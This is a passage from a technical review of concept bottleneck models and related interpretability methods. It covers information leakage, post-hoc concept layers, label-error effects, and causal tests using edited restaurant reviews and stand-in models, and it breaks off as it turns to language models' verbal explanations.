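An obvious remedy is to round the probabilities that a soft concept bottleneck model passes to its label predictor. The resulting hard model passes only yes or no. Both 0.93 and 0.97 become "yes", so the predictor can no longer separate crows from ravens by their wings. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. A model with soft concepts was still highly accurate, but with hard concepts its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

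*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats hard models as free of leakage by definition if the encoder learns the concepts independently of the task. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each defined by a random boundary between images, could reveal a surprising amount about the data. This is a problem for anyone who assumes that useful concepts are meaningful. But it isn't necessarily leakage under the definition above, because the true values of those concepts carry the information too.

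If the encoder and predictor learn jointly, rounding also doesn't prevent the encoder from passing information in a cruder way, through wrong answers. For example, it could answer "no" to black wings for every raven to signal the species. A check of concept accuracy would reveal this error.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, or zero if it is no higher. In the digit experiment, leakage is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The measure cannot detect leakage when the true concepts determine the label, as they do in the bird data of Koh and colleagues, because the best achievable accuracy is then 100% and no model can exceed it.

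Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this difficulty by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining each model. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and combinations but no longer describe the images they are attached to, so a model that really decides through its concepts should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, chance is 1 per cent.

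| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck | 1.0% |
| Park's latent class model | 1.0% |
| Stochastic concept bottleneck | 5.0% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | 65.3% |

The stochastic model allows for correlations between concepts. The label-free model learns its concepts from another AI model's judgements instead of human labels, and its developers fit it to a frozen network. It was also about 65 per cent accurate with the proper concepts, so its accuracy did not depend on its 892 concepts matching their names. Its label predictor takes continuous numbers as input, and these can carry information about the class regardless of their names.

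The hard model's result is less conclusive than it looks, because shuffling requires training a new model. Training an encoder on meaningless labels does little to produce useful features, whereas training it on proper labels may produce features that then leak. Park's other test keeps the original models and replaces all their concept predictions with the true values. If a model uses the concepts as named, its accuracy should not fall. On CIFAR-100, the hard model's accuracy rose from 62 to 75 per cent.

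The label-free model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, fell from 87 to 78 per cent after Park corrected 50 of its 143 concepts. Some of this fall may come from the method of correction. The model's concept values are continuous numbers with no obvious true value, so Park used the average for training images with the same concept label.

In Park's main comparison, the model with hard, yes-or-no concepts was only slightly less accurate than the one with soft concepts, scoring 67.3 per cent against 67.5 on birds and 38.0 against 39.3 on CIFAR-100. Park's own model keeps the hard concepts but adds hidden groups of concepts that tend to occur together. When a user confirms that someone in a picture is wearing earrings, for example, the model also raises the probability of a necklace.

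This makes each correction more useful. Five corrections brought the model's accuracy on birds to 96.9 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for the ordinary hard model. But Park used the same species-level labels as Koh and colleagues, so each correction supplied the typical attribute of the right species, which a person might not be able to see in the photograph. Real users also make mistakes. When Park made a fifth of the corrections wrong, average accuracy over the whole course of corrections fell from 96 to 83 per cent for the hard model, and from 99 to 94 per cent for Park's model when it took the error rate into account.

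### Penalising everything except the concept

Rounding removes the extra information after the encoder has produced it. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the training objective is the cause, because it requires each number to contain enough information to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information too. In the extreme case, a number could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective.

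They add the missing requirement to the training objective. A small extra function predicts the encoder's number from the true concept alone, and the objective penalizes the squared difference between the two, with a strength set by γ. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are fixed at 3 for yes and −3 for no. Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the penalty pulls the encoder's number for black wings towards 3 for both birds. The encoder also adds random noise to each number during training, which makes any small remaining difference harder to exploit.

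To test the method, the team left some attributes out of the concept list and measured how much information the encoder's numbers contained about them beyond what the true concepts provided. Each result is a share of the total uncertainty about the hidden attribute. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with the new one at its strictest setting, for hidden attributes relevant to the task. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple objects in controlled scenes, CUB is the bird collection, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

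| Images | Hidden information, standard | Hidden information, strictest | Label accuracy, standard | Label accuracy, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that a bottleneck does not guarantee faithfulness. On both collections, the standard model predicted every concept and almost every label correctly. But when the penalty left only the concepts, label accuracy fell to between 25 and 30 per cent. Most of the standard model's label accuracy therefore came from information outside its concept list, and neither its concept accuracy nor its label accuracy revealed this.

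The remedy works less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest penalty left nearly all the hidden information in place, and the team acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult for varied images. They also report that models with a later yes-or-no step retain about as much hidden information as standard ones. That comparison is unfair to the yes-or-no models because it measures the encoder's numbers before rounding, and the label predictor never receives the unrounded numbers.

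Correcting concepts also became more reliable. Correcting many concepts in a standard model sometimes increased its errors. The new models at weak and medium settings responded best to corrections on CIFAR-10 and CUB. On AwA2, where little had leaked, all the methods performed about equally well.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing leakage is the wrong goal. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every property a task will require, so most real concept lists are incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will make mistakes, however well it predicts the concepts it does have, unless the missing information reaches the label predictor some other way. If people care more about accuracy than interpretability, as some surveys suggest,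 they will not use a model strictly limited to such a list.

Leakage is benign, on this account, if it meets two requirements. Suppose that we can separate the model's numbers into parts that represent the named concepts and a remainder R. Sufficiency requires the remainder to supply everything relevant to the label that the concepts leave out:

I(Y;R | C) ≈ I(Y;X | C),

where X is the photograph and "| C" means "once the true concepts are known". Localisation requires the information about each named concept to sit in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. The crow model fails this requirement, because its information about the species sits in the number for wing colour, and a correction overwrites it.

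To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the label error after every named concept is set to its true value. The numbers for the named concepts then contain only those concepts, so any further improvement in predicting the label has to come from the remainder. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this error provably maximises sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges because networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using a corrected concept where it already is should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

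The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compared a model with 22 named numbers and 500 unnamed ones, trained with the new term, to an independently trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts and very little leakage. The two detected the concepts almost equally well, but the model with unnamed numbers identified 73.3 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for the bottleneck. It was also easy to correct, which it was not when trained without the new term.

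Espinosa Zarlenga then compared which five concepts had the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five. Two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, so the leaky model seemed to rank the concepts much as a strict one would. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable.

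The experiment shows that leakage does not always make a model hard to correct. It is weaker evidence on whether the concepts explain the model's decisions, because five large weights can match while 500 smaller ones together contribute more to the score. The difference in accuracy suggests that the smaller weights often decide the outcome, since it is hard to see how else the model could have identified so many more birds.

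Espinosa Zarlenga replies that strict models can't fully explain their predictions either when the concept list is incomplete. This confuses explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. A strict bottleneck with 22 concepts often gets the species wrong, but its concepts fully explain its predictions, including the wrong ones. The leaky model is right more often, but its concepts only partly explain its predictions.

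### Corrections that stop halfway

The new training term accounts for what happens after someone has corrected every concept. In practice, a doctor or birdwatcher will check only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied the effects of these partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026).

Sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections are safe. A model can provably satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept can still increase its squared error by any chosen amount. This can happen because the label predictor learns from combinations of numbers. Suppose the encoder misses black wings in backlit photographs and one of the unnamed numbers records the backlighting. The predictor can learn that backlighting with no black wings detected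 indicates a crow. If a user corrects the wing concept but the unnamed number stays the same, the predictor receives a combination that did not occur in training and may predict another bird.

The team then tested this on the bird photographs, this time with attributes labelled separately for each image. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models on each list and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They called a partial correction harmful if the average error across the images was higher than with no corrections. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting every concept slightly reduced the error on average, but 91.2 per cent of the sequences included at least one harmful partial correction. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of the relevant information.

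They reduced the problem by adding another term, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. The share of sequences with a harmful stage fell to 51.4 per cent, and the average worst increase in error fell by 93 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.2 to 78.1 per cent. The percentages of harmful sequences make the damage sound worse than it was, because any increase counts, and the average worst increase was only 0.0054 even before the extra term. But an average over thousands of photographs can hide large errors on some of them, which matters because a person correcting the model sees one photograph at a time.

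### Which conditions each side defends

Those who want to eliminate leakage want to preserve naming and, through it, coverage. If each number encodes only its concept, and the label predictor receives nothing else, then the named concepts account for the output. Espinosa Zarlenga still requires naming, in the form of localisation, but gives up coverage to improve accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga and Verghese and colleagues add a demand that is similar to use but distinct from it. When l is a weighted sum, changing a number always changes the class score by exactly the stated amount. Use requires only this, so it is satisfied even if the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. A harmful correction shows that the number does not work in the model as the named property should, given the other numbers.

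The better choice therefore depends on the user. A radiologist who wants an accurate grade and a way to correct obvious mistakes may reasonably prefer the leaky model, ideally trained with both extra terms. An auditor who needs to know everything that affected a decision should prefer strict yes-or-no concepts, or at least a model that keeps any unnamed information in a separate channel from the named concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues build models with such a channel. They restrain it during training so that the concepts take priority, and they propose a measure of interpretability for predictions that rely partly on it.

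## Concept layers added to a finished model

The models in the last section replace the existing network, and most need concept labels for their training images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this labelling and reuse most of the network. They freeze it up to a chosen layer, so g still maps a photograph to the same activation h. They find a vector v for each concept, much as TCAV does, using 50 pairs of example images that need not come from the task. The concept's score is (h · v)/(v · v), which measures how far the activation extends along v. Finally, they train a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with few non-zero weights, to predict the class from the concept scores.

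The explanation describes the new model rather than the original, because a new classifier has replaced the network's last step. The two models can perform very differently. On CIFAR-100, the original was right 70.1 per cent of the time and the version with 170 concepts 52.0 per cent. The gap was smaller on a set of skin images, where a version with eight concepts ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 94.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.3 per cent for the original.

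When the concept list is too poor, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second function that takes the model's activation itself as input and adds its output to the class scores. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0 per cent, but the second function uses no named concepts, so the explanation no longer covers the whole prediction. They found that the function mainly corrected wrong predictions, and they acknowledge that it could dominate the class scores if the concepts are inadequate.

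Concepts can also come from a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text. CLIP, a widely used one, converts a phrase such as "stripes" into a vector that can serve as the concept vector, so nobody has to collect examples. CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. Other methods use a vision-language model to label the task's own images, then fit the concept layer to those labels. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) instead extracts concepts from the activations first, then uses a multimodal model to name them.

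A finished network was not trained to arrange its activations by concept, which makes them harder to match to named concepts. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary network, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for their bottleneck models.

### Accuracy from meaningless concepts

If a classifier that receives only concept scores is accurate, it is tempting to conclude that the concepts are sound. A small example shows why this does not follow. Suppose the activation is (h₁, h₂) and the original network's zebra score is 3h₁. Someone picks two arbitrary directions and names them "thorns" and "beak":

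thorns = h₁ + 2h₂

beak = 3h₁ − h₂.

The thorns score plus twice the beak score equals 7h₁, so a classifier with a weight of 3/7 on thorns and 6/7 on beak reproduces the zebra score exactly. Its explanation would rate beaks twice as important as thorns for recognising zebras. The use condition holds because the weights are accurate, even though the concept names are meaningless.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the concept vectors are random, the expected squared error in reproducing a linear classifier has an upper limit that falls steadily as the number of concepts grows. This limit reaches zero once the number of concepts equals the number of values in the activation.

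Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that fewer concepts may be enough in practice, because activations tend to vary in far fewer independent ways than they have numbers. For example, if a third number h₃ always equals h₁ + h₂, two random concepts still determine all three. When the activations lie in a flat subspace like this one, the team can construct a classifier that recovers the original predictions exactly. For curved arrangements, they rely on a theorem that enough random projections roughly preserve the distances between activations. A sufficiently flexible classifier could then recover the lost detail.

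In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, bird photographs and synthetic images, accuracy with random concept layers approached that of the network without a concept layer as the layers grew larger. Layers built from real concept lists did only marginally better than random layers of the same size.

Srivastava and colleagues respond by comparing models when each decision depends on only a few concepts, typically five. So few random directions cannot rebuild the activation, which makes accuracy a more demanding test. But nobody has yet checked whether the names of those concepts are correct.

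### Concepts learned from unlike images

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore examine the concept layer separately from the classifier. They call a layer "faithful" if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's images, which this report calls the naming condition. Meeting this condition does not show that the output depends on the concepts as stated, and a layer that meets it can still leak.

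Their main experiment uses the coloured, textured shapes that Nicolson and colleagues designed. Each image contains one object from one of 36 classes, such as "red striped square". Shape, colour and texture define the class, so there is a correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts. The team compared the usual trained classifier with one that applies this rule to the same concept scores. Both should succeed if each score measures the concept it is named after, but only the trained classifier can use the information if it is under the wrong names.

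| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Correct-rule classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images of several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Unlike images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
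| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Guessing would score 0.028. The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy reveals none of the failures.

The first four rows differ only in the images used to teach the layer its concepts. When trained on the unlike images, the layer was 98 per cent accurate on images of that kind, so an analyst who tested it only on those would have found nothing wrong. A direction that separates striped patterns from other patterns may not separate a small striped square from a plain one.

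To detect this problem in advance, the team borrow a result from research on moving models between datasets:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept images + d/2 + other terms,

where d measures how different the two sets of activations are. They treat the other terms as constant or negligible, on the assumption that the concept means the same thing in both sets. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. If it can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it never makes a mistake, d is 2, and the limit on the task error is then at least 1, which rules nothing out.

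The estimate is more useful for comparing image collections than as a guarantee. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on the synthetic images and above 0.85 in a test with bird photographs and Broden, a general collection labelled with concepts. The estimate is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task, but it could raise false alarms when two collections differ in something irrelevant to the concept, such as brightness.

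### Random and systematic label errors

Labelling the task's own images avoids the shift between datasets but introduces wrong labels, whose effect depends on which images are mislabelled. Suppose 100 photographs show a boat and 100 don't, and 50 of those without a boat show open water. One labeller makes 50 mistakes by getting a random quarter of each group wrong. Another also makes 50 mistakes, by labelling every boat correctly but also answering "boat" for the 50 pictures of open water.

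A simple concept layer cannot memorise which photographs the first labeller got wrong, so it learns the average label, which is 0.75 for photographs with boats and 0.25 for the rest. A cut-off at 0.5 then classifies every photograph correctly. The second labeller consistently mistakes open water for a boat, so the layer learns to do the same.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition under which a layer trained on imperfect labels is as good as one trained on true labels. For every number hⱼ in the activation,

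average of (assigned label − true label) × hⱼ = 0.

This means that the mistakes do not correlate with anything the network represents. The second labeller violates the condition because the mistakes correlate with water. Strictly, the first labeller does too, since every mistake on a picture of a boat is a missed boat, and every mistake on another picture is a boat reported where there is none. That is why the learned averages shrink towards 0.5. The yes-or-no answers stay the same, so the condition is stricter than they require.

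The experiment with 25 per cent random errors fits this account. The layer matched its faulty training labels 75 per cent of the time but the true labels 98 per cent of the time, and the correct-rule classifier scored 0.98.

Labels from vision models gave much worse results. Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs, rarely detected most of the concepts in images of geometric shapes on a white background. The layer trained on its labels still had a concept accuracy of 0.85, because most concepts are absent from any one image. If there were ten concepts and each object had three, a layer that marked every concept as absent would be right 70 per cent of the time but could not identify any object. Average concept accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a layer names concepts correctly.

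Cosine similarity with the true concept vectors is no better. It was 0.02 for both the Grounding DINO layer and the layer trained with random errors, though the second layer's concept scores were nearly all correct. Very different directions can detect the same concept, as with the two image collections that Ramaswamy and colleagues compared.

The team also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their mistakes correlate with the activations, where lower is better. Grounding DINO ranks best on this measure, with an average of 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. The correct-rule classifier gives the opposite order, with scores of 0.04 for Grounding DINO, 0.54 for CLIP and 0.78 for DINOv3.

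The differences between the correlations are very small, and averaging over all the network's units may dilute the few that matter for a concept. A correlation also ignores how large the errors are, even though bad naming, according to the team's analysis, requires errors that are both large and systematic. The ranking is hard to recommend on this evidence. It also requires true concept labels, and anyone who has those can test the concept scores directly.

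These results come from synthetic images that are poorly suited to the labelling models, so 0.04 does not estimate how well Grounding DINO would do on ordinary photographs. But the underlying problem also occurs outside synthetic images. For the first 50 concepts in the bird collection, the mistakes of all three labelling models correlated significantly with the activations. Debole and Passerini (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, likewise found that labels from vision-language models can differ noticeably from those of experts, depending on the task.

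A few expert labels may be enough to make concepts more accurate. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to spread expert labels to similar images, with similarity measured in the vision-language model's activations. Even when experts had labelled only 1 per cent of the data, the resulting concepts were more accurate than those from vision-language labels alone.

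### Removing concepts from a model built on CLIP

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep the model from exploiting meaningless concepts by not training a separate classifier. They freeze CLIP and add two concept layers, one for images and one for text. For the concept "red crown", the image layer might give a high score to a photograph, and the text layer might give a high score to a species name. The model multiplies the two scores for each concept, then adds the five largest products and scales the sum to get the species' score.

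This makes it harder to assign arbitrary weights to concepts, since the weights must come from the text layer. A concept could still be misnamed, because the team trains both layers partly to classify correctly, and the layers could end up sharing a meaning that differs from the concept's name.

The team tested whether the highlighted concepts matter by measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness on bird photographs, where the full model is 76.46 per cent accurate. They kept or removed the concepts that contributed most to the prediction, then did the same with randomly chosen concepts that had also contributed.

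| Accuracy after | One concept | Two concepts | Three concepts | Five concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the top ones | 40.36% | 62.28% | 72.59% | 76.46% |
| Keeping only random ones | 19.21% | 38.91% | 57.24% | 75.04% |
| Removing the top ones | 43.16% | 20.90% | 7.58% | 2.02% |
| Removing random ones | 58.79% | 41.19% | 27.24% | 8.51% |

Keeping only the top five concepts preserves the full accuracy, but the design almost guarantees this. The score already consists of the five largest contributions, and since no contribution is negative, deleting the others cannot raise another species' score. Keeping five random contributing concepts also preserves nearly all the accuracy, because each prediction typically uses only about ten. The results for three concepts are more informative. Keeping the top three preserves 15 percentage points more accuracy than keeping three random ones,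 and removing the top three lowers accuracy far more. The ranking therefore identifies the concepts that the prediction depends on most.

None of this tests whether the concepts are named correctly, since shuffling their labels would leave every figure in the table unchanged. The correct-rule test of Schmalwasser and colleagues can detect wrong names, but not whether the trained classifier uses each concept as its importance score indicates, so a post-hoc bottleneck needs both kinds of test.

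Shi and colleagues checked the naming separately. For each of 60 bird concepts, they showed the language model GPT-4o the images that most activated the concept and a random group of images, without saying which was which. It labelled 67 per cent of the strongly activating images and 31 per cent of the random ones as matching the concept. The names are therefore informative, but they did not fit a third of the images that should have been the clearest examples.

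In another experiment, the team slightly increased the scores of concepts that a detector had marked as present in each photograph. Accuracy on birds rose to 83.16 per cent, but fell to 53.54 per cent when the team shuffled which concept each mark referred to. This is some evidence that the concept names matter. However, the team's labelling procedure uses the detector to check only for concepts listed for the image's true class, so the marks may have revealed part of the correct answer.

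When the team instead kept only the concepts marked as present and set all others to zero, accuracy fell to 52.50 per cent. Much of the model's performance therefore depends on concepts that the detector did not find in the photograph. Incomplete labels explain some of this. In an audit of 151 images, people judged that 72.9 per cent of a sample of strongly active concepts outside the detector's list were present, while the rest were active without being visible.

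### A medical audit, concept by concept

An average over many concepts can hide the ones that fail. *ConceptSMILE* reports results separately for three concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. It audits MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model that answers a fixed prompt. Either system could supply concept scores. The experiment doesn't include diagnosis, so it tests whether the scores respond to the right evidence but doesn't show whether a classifier would use them.

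The procedure divides each image into about seven regions, blacks out different combinations of them 50 times and records how each concept's score changes. One measure is the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence is hidden and how far the score moves. For the vision-language model, this correlation was 0.58 to 0.71 for blood vessels across four image collections, but only 0.18 to 0.45 for lesions. MedSAM did better on lesions, at 0.41 to 0.62, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.50 on vessels.

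The audit also adds a date or a hospital logo to the image and measures how much the new explanation overlaps with the original, where 1 means no change. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc barely changed with a date, with overlaps of 0.96 to 0.98. With a logo, the overlap stayed above 0.9 in three collections but dropped to 0.45 in the fourth. The vision-language model's overlap with a date was 0.98 or above for lesions, but between 0.43 and 0.67 for the optic disc.

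The audit covered only ten images from each collection, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. As in other deletion tests, the black patches themselves may also have caused some of the changes. Still, reliability differed so much between concepts that a single figure for either system would mislead a doctor who relied on it for one particular sign.

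## Testing concept effects with edited texts and trained stand-in models

Blacking out part of a photograph removes everything in that part, not just the concept being tested. Text allows a finer test, because someone can rewrite a sentence to change one concept and leave the others alone. A concept's causal effect on a model is the change in the model's output when only that concept changes in the input.

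Suppose a model predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, and it gives 3.8 stars to "The lobster was excellent and the price was fair, but the waiter was rude." Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" flips the view of the food, while the comments on price and service stay the same. If the model now predicts 2.1 stars, then

effect of the food = f(edited review) − f(original review) = 2.1 − 3.8 = −1.7.

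An explanation's error can now be measured. If the explanation implies that bad food would lower this review's rating by 1.2 stars, it is off by 0.5 stars. The test directly measures whether the model uses a concept, since a concept that the model encodes but ignores has an effect of zero. It also needs only the model's outputs, so it works on commercial models whose activations are secret.

It is difficult to edit a text so that only one concept changes. A diner who had been served terrible lobster would probably have written a different review, with more about the lobster and perhaps a complaint about the price. Nobody can observe both reviews of the same evening, so any edited text is an approximation. The tester also has to decide whether other concepts may change along with the edited one. Keeping the comment on price fixed isolates the effect of the food, while letting it change as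 it would have in reality gives the total effect of bad food, including its effect through the comment on price. Researchers have measured both effects, and the two can differ considerably.

### Reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited each review to change its view of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or absent, and to keep everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other people then labelled each text, and for 99 per cent of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

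The table shows how much ratings shift on average when an aspect is changed from negative to positive, both for people and for a BERT model trained to predict people's ratings.

| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The order is the same, but BERT appears to react more strongly to service and ambiance than people do. A faithful explanation of BERT should report 1.42 for service, even though 0.98 is closer to how diners judge restaurants.

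The team used these edits to compare explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, with a simple baseline. To estimate how bad food would change the model's output for a review, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and the same views on everything else, then subtracts the model's output for the first review from its output for the second. Most methods did worse than this baseline, and only two matched it on any measure of error.

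This result was striking in 2022, but the comparison was uneven. The baseline used information about which change it had to predict, whereas TCAV and ConceptSHAP had no information about whether the edit would make the food good, bad or unmentioned. TCAV also measures the effect of a small step along a concept vector, not the effect of rewriting a sentence. Its poor result is therefore good evidence that its scores cannot predict the effects of edits, but weaker evidence that they misstate the effect of that small step.

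### Training a stand-in to predict the effect of an edit

Wu and colleagues used the edited reviews to train their Causal Proxy Model, the second network introduced at the start of this report. It predicts the effect of an edit, so nobody has to write the edit to get an explanation.

They start with an exact copy of the original model and reserve a block of activations in one layer for each concept. In BERT, each block has 192 numbers. One part of the training makes the copy give the same output as the original on real reviews. The other part uses three texts: a review x that praises the food, an edited version x′ that criticises it, and an unrelated review s that also criticises the food. It works as follows:

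1. The copy processes s, and the researchers save its food block.
2. The copy processes x, but they overwrite its food block with the saved one.
3. They adjust the copy's weights so that its output moves closer to the original model's output for x′.

The copy never receives x′, so the swapped block is its only source for the fact that the food is now bad. Training therefore pushes the copy to store the information it needs about food in that block. Another training term rewards the copy if a small network can predict each concept's label from that concept's block.

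To explain a new review, the researchers swap in a food block from any training review with the desired view of the food. The estimated effect is

copy(review with the swapped block) − original(review).

The original model outputs a probability for each of the five ratings, so an effect is a list of five changes in probability. The table gives the average straight-line distance between the estimated and measured lists when the training pairs came from human edits. One competing method in the table uses GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, to edit the review and then runs the edited review through the original model.

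| Model explained | Best earlier method | GPT-3's edits | Copy with swapped blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

For BERT, the copy reduced the error from 0.74 to 0.45. The copies clearly beat the earlier methods but were only about as good as GPT-3's edits. They are more practical than the edits because they do not require a call to a large language model for every explanation. A simpler version, which adds a special token such as "food: negative" to the review instead of swapping activations, also had an error of 0.45 on BERT.

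The earlier methods had not used edited texts, so the extra data might explain some of the improvement. But when Wu and colleagues gave the same edits to S-Learner, which predicts a review's concept labels and then estimates the output from them, its error on BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The quality of the pairs mattered more, since the token version's error rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when they replaced the human edits with real reviews that had the desired labels. Crowdworkers also wrote the edits in the test set, so the copies may have partly learned how crowdworkers edit.

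Replacing the original with the copy, as the team suggests, lowers the error but does not eliminate it. The error was 0.38 when the BERT copy was used to explain its own outputs, because swapping a block in the copy does not have quite the same effect as giving the copy an edited review.

### The same effects from a different computation

Matching effects, like matching outputs, do not show that a copy computes its ratings the same way as the original. Suppose one model scores the food and the service separately and adds the scores, while another counts the favourable words in the review and subtracts the unfavourable ones. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" could lower both ratings by the same amount, even though the second model has no separate score for food. Their ratings would differ on a review that called the lobster "excellent, excellent, excellent", because the second model would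 count every repetition.

The Causal Proxy Model starts with the original model's weights, so it probably keeps some of the original's computation. But it is trained to gather information about food into one block. Finding that information there shows how the copy works, but isn't evidence that the original has such a block.

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, give their stand-in a structure that people can inspect: a causal graph whose arrows run between concepts and from concepts to the original model's score. In a fraud model, for example, an arrow might run from "good customer history" to "suspicious device" and another from there to "fraud". An expert or a statistical algorithm has to supply the graph. A network then predicts a starting value for each concept from the input, and the graph adjusts it:

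concept = σ(constant + starting value + weighted sum of the concepts with arrows into it),

where σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The original model's score is computed in much the same way, but without a starting value of its own. To measure a concept's effect, the team set it to present or absent and recompute the score.

The method was tested on a network that recognises warblers in bird photographs and on another that detects fraudulent purchases. In the table, fidelity is 100 per cent minus the average difference between the stand-in's score and the original network's.

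| Stand-in | Fidelity on birds | Fidelity on fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph with fixed weights | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Causal graph with weights that vary by input | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck trained to copy the original | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The graph with varying weights does better than a network free to use the input in any way because the function that sets its weights receives the original model's score as an input. The graph can therefore reproduce the score without relying much on what the concepts mean, so its high fidelity is weak evidence of coverage. The other figures are also less impressive than they look, because only about 13 per cent of the bird photographs show warblers. If the original model's scores average about 0.13, a stand-in that always output zero would have a fidelity of about 87 per cent.

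A more basic limitation is that Moreira and colleagues compared the stand-in with the original only on unedited inputs, so they did not test whether changing a concept in a photograph affects the original as the graph predicts. The effects are causal within the graph, but it is an assumption that they also hold for the original model. The researchers also acknowledge that the method needs a complete list of concepts, which many tasks will not have.

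Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) build causal graphs for large language models in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*. The model being explained proposes the concepts, labels each text with the answers each concept supports, and writes edited texts to fill in rare combinations. An algorithm then infers the graph's arrows. The team note that many graphs can fit the same data, so the algorithm needs further assumptions to choose one. They also require all influence from the text to pass through the concepts.

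The test was whether the concepts with arrows into the model's answer predict that answer better than other sets of concepts do. For Gemini 2 Flash on medical diagnosis, the chosen concepts predicted 67 per cent of the answers, against an average of 61 per cent for the other sets and 33 per cent for guessing. On film reviews, the figures were 80, 77 and 50 per cent. The advantage is small, especially since the average includes sets with very few concepts. A simple classifier using the chosen concepts also failed to predict a third of the model's diagnoses, so the graph's coverage is far from complete.

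### Stated and measured influence in language models

A large language model can also give a verbal explanation, such as "Candidate B has better problem-solving skills". Such an explanation implies that some concepts influenced the answer and, by omission, that others did not. Editing the question lets researchers check both implications.

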